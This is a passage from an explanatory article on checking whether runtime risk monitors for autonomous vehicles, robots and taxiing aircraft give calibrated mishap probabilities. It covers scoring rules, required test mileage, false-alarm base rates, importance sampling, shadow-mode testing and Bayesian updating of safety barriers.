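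$$P(a \text{ is more dangerous than } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}.$$

The scores gave earlier and more precise warnings than conventional measures on two real driving datasets. Li and colleagues consider it sufficient for a warning system that the scores are in the right order. That is reasonable for a warning light, because engineers can set its threshold by counting false alarms, but a ship's controller that multiplies the probability of a grounding by its cost needs the probability itself to be accurate.

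Calibration can also differ across the range of predictions. *CoSel* (2026) presents a driving system that can add data from roadside units and other sources to a car's own detections. In two simulated towns, predicted collision risks of 35%, 65% and 75% corresponded to observed frequencies of 24%, 46% and 57%, so the system overestimated risk in this range. It underestimated risk at the bottom of the range. When the car relied on its own detections, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero led to a collision. Using data from all sources cut this to 2.4%, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk stayed almost the same, at 7.4 and 7.9 percentage points. An average can therefore hide the errors that matter most, which are those in predictions of zero, because these predictions allow a car to continue.

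### Scoring two sets of forecasts

A scoring rule turns a set of forecasts and outcomes into a single number. Let p be the predicted probability for each of N situations, and let c be 1 if a mishap followed and 0 if not. The two most common rules are

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-c_i)^2,$$

$$\text{logarithmic score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[c_i\ln p_i+(1-c_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

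A lower score is better for both. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true probability. The comparison of ReSonAte with a fixed collision rate used a log-likelihood, which is closely related to the logarithmic score but has the opposite sign.

In this invented example, two monitors rate the same ten encounters, two of which end in a collision:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
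| First collision | 40% | 90% |
| Second collision | 40% | 1% |
| Three harmless encounters | 40% | 1% |
| Five other harmless encounters | 1% | 1% |
| Brier score | 0.120 | 0.099 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.342 | 0.479 |

Monitor B has the better Brier score because it was nearly right nine times out of ten, but monitor A has the better logarithmic score because B gave the second collision only a 1% chance. That error accounts for almost all of B's logarithmic score, and a forecast of 0% would have made the score infinite. The logarithmic score's heavier penalty for such errors is usually appropriate for a safety monitor.

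A forecast of 20% for each of these ten encounters, two of which ended in collisions, would have a Brier score of 0.160 and a log loss of 0.500. It is perfectly calibrated on this sample but useless for deciding when to slow down, because it never changes. A monitor that gave both collisions 90% and all the harmless encounters 60% would rank them perfectly but score worse than the constant forecast, with a Brier score of 0.290 and a log loss of 0.754.

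### A robot in a crowded corridor

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) applied both scores to a simulated robot that plans its path under a limit on collision risk. The robot drove 36 m along a corridor among up to 18 pedestrians. Serfling and colleagues deliberately made it underestimate or overestimate the uncertainty in its own position and in the pedestrians' predicted movements.

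When the robot was overconfident about both in the densest crowd, its average predicted risk was 0.09%, but it was in collision in 4.8% of time steps. Its logarithmic score was 1.04, much worse than the 0.19 that a constant forecast of 4.8% would have scored. Its Brier score was 0.047, almost the same as the constant forecast's 0.046. When mishaps are rare, a model can underestimate their probability fifty-fold and still have a good Brier score.

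Exaggerating the uncertainty did not reliably make the robot safer. When Serfling and colleagues exaggerated only the uncertainty about the pedestrians, the robot drove slowly and reached its goal in 95% of runs. When they also exaggerated the uncertainty about the robot's own position, it sped up, its average predicted risk halved and its success rate fell to 67%. They call this probability dilution. Suppose a robot would hit a person standing anywhere in an area of 2 m². If the person is equally likely to be anywhere within a 10 m² area that includes it, the risk is 20%. If the larger area grows to 100 m², the risk falls to 2%, below a limit of 5%, even though the person's position is less certain. Overstating the uncertainty of each sensor can therefore make the estimated risk too low.

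The average predicted risk was too low in all 12 tested combinations of crowd density and confidence. But the errors were artificial, and a real robot's errors may follow a different pattern.

Serfling and colleagues found no earlier systematic comparison of predicted and observed collision rates for planners that act on their own predictions. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used data from real operation to check whether a runtime monitor's mishap probabilities are calibrated. *MotoSafety* (2026) reports that predicted collision probabilities closely matched observed frequencies, but its data come from a motorcycle simulator.

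### Finding the numbers that matter

Even without mishap data, engineers can use a sensitivity analysis to find out which of a model's numbers most need to be right. They change one probability at a time and recalculate the result. The table shows the results for the invented network of fog and a camera fault, once the vehicle has observed fog.

| Probability doubled | Change | Probability of a mishap in fog |
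|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.2% |
| Working camera misses an obstacle in fog | 10% to 20% | 4.2% |
| Missed obstacle leads to a mishap | 20% to 40% | 4.4% |
| Camera has a fault | 2% to 4% | 2.4% |
| Faulty camera misses an obstacle in fog | 50% to 100% | 2.4% |
| Detected obstacle leads to a mishap | 0.1% to 0.2% | 2.3% |

The team should spend its testing budget on the first two probabilities, since doubling any of the others hardly changes the result. With a limit of 1%, the vehicle slows down in fog unless a working camera misses fewer than about 3.6% of obstacles there. An expert who is unsure whether the figure is 8% or 12% doesn't need to settle it, because the decision is the same either way.

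Changing one number at a time can miss combined errors. The vehicle should still slow down if only one of the two important probabilities is really half as large, but not if both are, because the probability of a mishap is then 0.7%. Engineers can look for such cases by drawing all the probabilities at random from plausible ranges and counting how often the decision changes. The result still depends on those ranges, and recalculating cannot reveal a node missing from the network.

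### Testing the arrows

A missing arrow in a Bayesian network represents an independence assumption, which engineers can check against records. The fog network has no arrow between fog and camera fault. Suppose the records cover 10,000 encounters, of which 1,000 were in fog and 200 involved a camera fault. If fog and faults are independent, about 20 of the faults should have occurred in fog. If 35 did, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

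The network also has no direct arrow from fog to mishap, which implies that fog doesn't change the chance of a mishap once the camera has missed an obstacle. This is doubtful because fog also makes it harder for nearby drivers to see. To test it, engineers compare how often misses lead to mishaps in fog and in clear weather. The 10,000 encounters would include only about 250 misses, 108 of them in fog. If a miss led to a mishap 30% of the time in fog and 20% in clear weather, an ordinary statistical test would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

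Such tests are weaker towards the mishap end of the graph, where there are fewer data. If a test finds no dependence there, the sample may just be too small to reveal it. In large graphs, tests can also find dependence where there is none. A network with 20 nodes has 190 pairs, so at the usual 5% level about ten would appear dependent by chance even if none were.

### How many miles are enough?

After n hours without a mishap, the 95% upper bound on a machine's mishap rate is about 3/n per hour. The figure of three billion flight hours for aircraft comes from this rule, which also applies to short trials. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports no false alarms in 40 trials of a packing robot, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per trial. The monitor detected 15 of the 18 failures, which is consistent with a true detection rate between 59% and 96%.

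The classic calculation for cars dates from 2016, when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a death, the number of miles without a death needed for confidence C is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

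Waymo's fleet has now driven about that far. According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its stated pace of over 4 million miles a week, the fleet must have passed 275 million in early July.

That does not complete the demonstration, because at least one death occurred during those miles. *Data*, an article on the news site tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo's software may not have been to blame, but Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test fatal crashes separately.

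The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Waymo pools miles from many software releases. This is a fair way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but miles driven on older releases are weaker evidence about the current one.

Estimating a rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which 96 deaths would occur at the human rate. Waymo would take around 40 years to drive that far at 4 million miles a week. Less serious crashes are more informative because they happen more often. Waymo's figures imply about 180 crashes with any injury, enough to estimate their overall rate to within about 15%. If the cars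 had recorded a risk estimate throughout, engineers could sort those crashes into five levels of predicted risk and check the rate at each level to within about a third. They could not do the same for serious injury or death, which only about three crashes caused.

### False alarms when danger is rare

When dangerous cases are rare, even a good monitor's alarms are also unreliable. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a million cases include 100 dangerous ones, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 safe cases. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct.

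The same monitor would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of safe and dangerous cases, where 99% of its alarms would be right. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) acknowledges this difficulty and states that measuring false-alarm rates relevant to real use would require much longer driving logs. One of its two test sets consists entirely of safety-critical scenarios. In the other, which uses recorded drives, between 7.4% and 8.1% of cases count as collisions. At 8%, 90% of the example monitor's alarms would be right.

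Whether a 1% probability of danger is high enough to act on depends on the action. An alarm that raises the probability a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, may well justify easing off the accelerator but not an emergency stop. A calibrated monitor would report the 1%, so the controller could respond in proportion.

Engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,000 safe cases for half the alarms to be right. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets alarm thresholds using only successful runs, which are easy to collect. In a simple version, engineers record the highest risk score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, if conditions stay the same. Guaranteeing a rate of one in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 successful runs.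 The method also cannot guarantee that the monitor catches any failures, because it uses no data on them.

### Near misses and weighted simulation

Engineers often use near misses in place of collisions because near misses are far more common. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025) uses data from a fleet of 354 drivers in Ireland who covered 8.1 million km in a year. At the American death rate, that distance would produce about 0.05 deaths, far too few to fit a model. The fleet's warning systems, however, recorded enough events to build weekly risk profiles of the drivers.

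Testing a risk estimate against near misses requires an extra assumption about how they relate to collisions. Suppose one near miss in 500 becomes a collision in clear weather and one in 50 does so on ice. If engineers applied a single conversion rate to both, even a model with perfectly calibrated near-miss probabilities would understate the danger of ice relative to clear weather by a factor of ten. They need data on real collisions, or a good simulation, to check the rate in each condition.

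Simulation can produce the collisions themselves if engineers make dangerous conditions more common than they are. They then have to correct for this. In importance sampling, each simulated mishap counts in proportion to how much more often its conditions occur in reality than in the simulation:

$$\text{estimated mishap probability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Here x stands for the conditions in a run, p for their real frequency and q for their frequency in the simulation.

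Suppose one encounter in 10,000 combines thick fog with a failing radar, a fifth of these encounters end in a collision, and the risk of collision is otherwise negligible. Engineers would need five million ordinary simulation runs to produce 100 collisions. If they put the dangerous combination in half of their runs, they need only 1,000. Each collision then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

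The saving depends on knowing p. If the combination actually occurs once in 2,000 encounters, the estimate is five times too low, no matter how many runs the engineers add. The estimate also leaves out any risk from conditions that the simulation never includes.

### Searching for risky scenes

Engineers may not know which conditions to make more common. Ramakrishna and colleagues built two samplers that search for these conditions, using the same simulated car as ReSonAte. A scene specifies the road segment, rain, cloud, time of day, traffic and camera faults. Limits keep successive scenes plausible. For example, rain can change by at most 5 points on a 100-point scale from one scene to the next.

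The first sampler, Random Neighborhood Search, picks scenes at random until one has a high risk score. It then tries similar scenes nearby until it has found at least six neighbours, and jumps to a new random place. The second, Guided Bayesian Optimization, fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and chooses the next scene by maximising

$$\mu(x)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x),$$

where μ is the predicted score and σ its uncertainty. A larger β sends the search into less familiar territory. Ramakrishna and colleagues used 30.

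The risk score adds ReSonAte's average collision rate for the scene to a penalty for actual infractions: 0.7 for running a stop sign, 0.8 for running a red light and 1 for leaving the route. A scene counts as high-risk if its score is above 0.65, the 95th percentile of scores in earlier calibration scenes. Each method generated 250 scenes. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Method | High-risk scenes | Time in minutes | High-risk scenes per hour |
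|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 56% | 309 | 27 |
| Random search | 66% | 323 | 31 |
| Halton sequence (evenly spread points) | 71% | 315 | 34 |
| Random Neighborhood Search | 83% | 332 | 38 |
| Guided Bayesian Optimization | 92% | 897 | 15 |

Guided Bayesian Optimization found the largest share of high-risk scenes but the fewest per hour, because fitting the Gaussian process slows as scenes accumulate. It would be worth using when each simulation takes much longer than the fitting. For this car, the simpler sampler worked better, though it was only slightly better than the Halton sequence.

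The threshold for "high-risk" was also low. Random search exceeded it 66% of the time, but would have exceeded it about 5% of the time if the calibration scenes had resembled the test scenes.

A more serious problem for validation is that the score includes ReSonAte's own estimate, so the search favors scenes that ReSonAte already rates as dangerous and may miss those whose risk it underestimates. To test the risk model, engineers should search for scenes where a collision follows a low estimate. They also cannot estimate a collision rate from the samplers' results, because the samplers do not supply the weights that importance sampling needs.

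The scenes can still help improve the car. Ramakrishna and colleagues retrained its neural network with 50 of the high-risk scenes, and the number of test scenes with infractions fell from 11 of 80 to 6. That difference could be due to chance. The test set also included scenes in which the system had previously failed, which put the original network at a disadvantage.

### Mishaps that the monitor prevents

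A monitor that intervenes changes the outcomes engineers need to test it. Suppose it correctly estimates a 20% risk of collision in each of 1,000 situations, and the braking it triggers prevents nine collisions out of ten. Engineers then count 20 collisions instead of 200. If they conclude that the monitor overestimates risk and scale its estimates down to 2%, the car may stop braking in these situations, and the other 180 collisions will happen.

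In shadow mode, the monitor runs but cannot affect the vehicle. Engineers can learn how often it would raise an alarm, whether its inputs arrive in time, and how well it predicts events that nobody interferes with, such as the car ahead changing lanes. They can also compare two versions of a monitor on the same journeys.

Most of the collisions that could test a risk estimate never happen, because whoever is driving also tries to avoid them. Kalra and Paddock describe how test drivers take over before an impending failure and developers later analyse what the car would have done. That analysis needs a model of how other road users would have reacted. The calibration test in *CoSel* doesn't need such a model, because it checks hypothetical paths against the recorded movements of other road users. Those movements don't change when the car takes a different path, so the test counts some collisions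 that would not have happened, for example because a pedestrian would have stepped back.

Shadow data also come from the wrong mix of situations. A monitor that slows a van early will seldom encounter the short gaps that are common in the records of a van without one, so its calibration in shadow mode may not hold once it takes control.

Engineers could withhold the monitor's response at random in a small share of cases. If the monitor skips a gentle slowdown in 1% of low-risk situations, each outcome observed without the slowdown represents 100 similar situations. This is defensible only when an independent emergency brake remains active, and never in the situations the monitor rates as most dangerous. Testing the earlier links in the model is safer, because engineers can observe whether a camera detected an obstacle or a backup system engaged even when the car avoids the collision.

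### Updating the model in service

Denney and Pai use such intermediate events to revise the risk model for a taxiing aircraft between missions. They are concerned about practical drift, in which operators gradually loosen safeguards to improve performance. No accident follows, so the looser practice comes to seem safe.

The bow-tie diagram has two threats, a controller malfunction and obscured runway markings. The top event is that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, and the consequence is that it runs off the side of the runway. One barrier disengages the learned camera system when that system becomes unreliable, and the last barrier is emergency braking.

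Suppose the barrier succeeded s times and failed f times in tests before deployment. Denney and Pai represent its reliability as a beta distribution with parameters s and f. After y successes and x failures in service, the parameters become s + y and f + x, and the expected reliability is

$$\frac{s+y}{s+f+y+x}.$$

In an illustrative example, the barrier that disengages the camera system fails in 8 of 32 flight tests, so its initial reliability is 24/32, or 75%. Operators then let the aircraft drift further before disengaging, to get more traffic through the runway. By the original requirement, the barrier fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations, which lowers its reliability to 30/42, or 71%.

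Denney and Pai also raise the probability of obscured markings. The initial estimate is 10/200 = 5%, and four occurrences in ten more operations raise it to 14/210 = 6.7%. With both changes, the probability of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.39 in 100,000. They express this as a risk ratio of 1.49, which is the current probability divided by the approved one. The formal risk category stays the same, so an operator who looked only at the category would miss the increase.

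Operators then also delay the emergency brake, and its reliability falls to 96%. The probability of running off the runway rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved figure and above the permitted limit. No aircraft has left the runway yet, and at that rate one would do so only about once in 4,200 operations. It could therefore take years for accidents to reveal the higher risk, whereas barrier failures provide evidence of it within weeks.

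Ten operations provide little evidence, however. Denney and Pai set an alarm for more than two barrier failures in ten operations. A barrier that was still 75% reliable would have a 47% chance of triggering it and a 22% chance of failing four or more times. The updated reliability of 71% has a 95% range of roughly 57% to 84%, but their prototype uses only the average in the risk model. They plan to include the uncertainty later.

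The example also counts the six operations without a failure as successes of the barrier, although the markings may have been clear and the barrier unnecessary. If obscured markings are the only reason to use the barrier and they occurred four times, it failed every time it was needed. Its reliability should then be 24/36, or 67%, and the risk ratio would be roughly 1.7 instead of 1.49. If the markings were obscured all ten times, the probability of obscured markings should rise to 20/210, or 9.5%, and the risk ratio would be roughly 2.1. An operator using this method has to record each time a barrier is needed as well as each time it fails.

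Mixing old and new data is also a problem when the barrier itself has changed. The 32 flight tests used the original setting, and they outnumber the ten operations with the looser setting by more than three to one. The reliability estimated from the new data alone is 60%. Denney and Pai acknowledge that their statistical model may suit only the early data and needs rechecking as more arrive. One way to check it is to predict the number of failures in each new batch before adding the batch to the data. The updated model predicts about three failures in the next ten operations. Several batches in a row with five or six failures would show that the old tests no longer describe the barrier.
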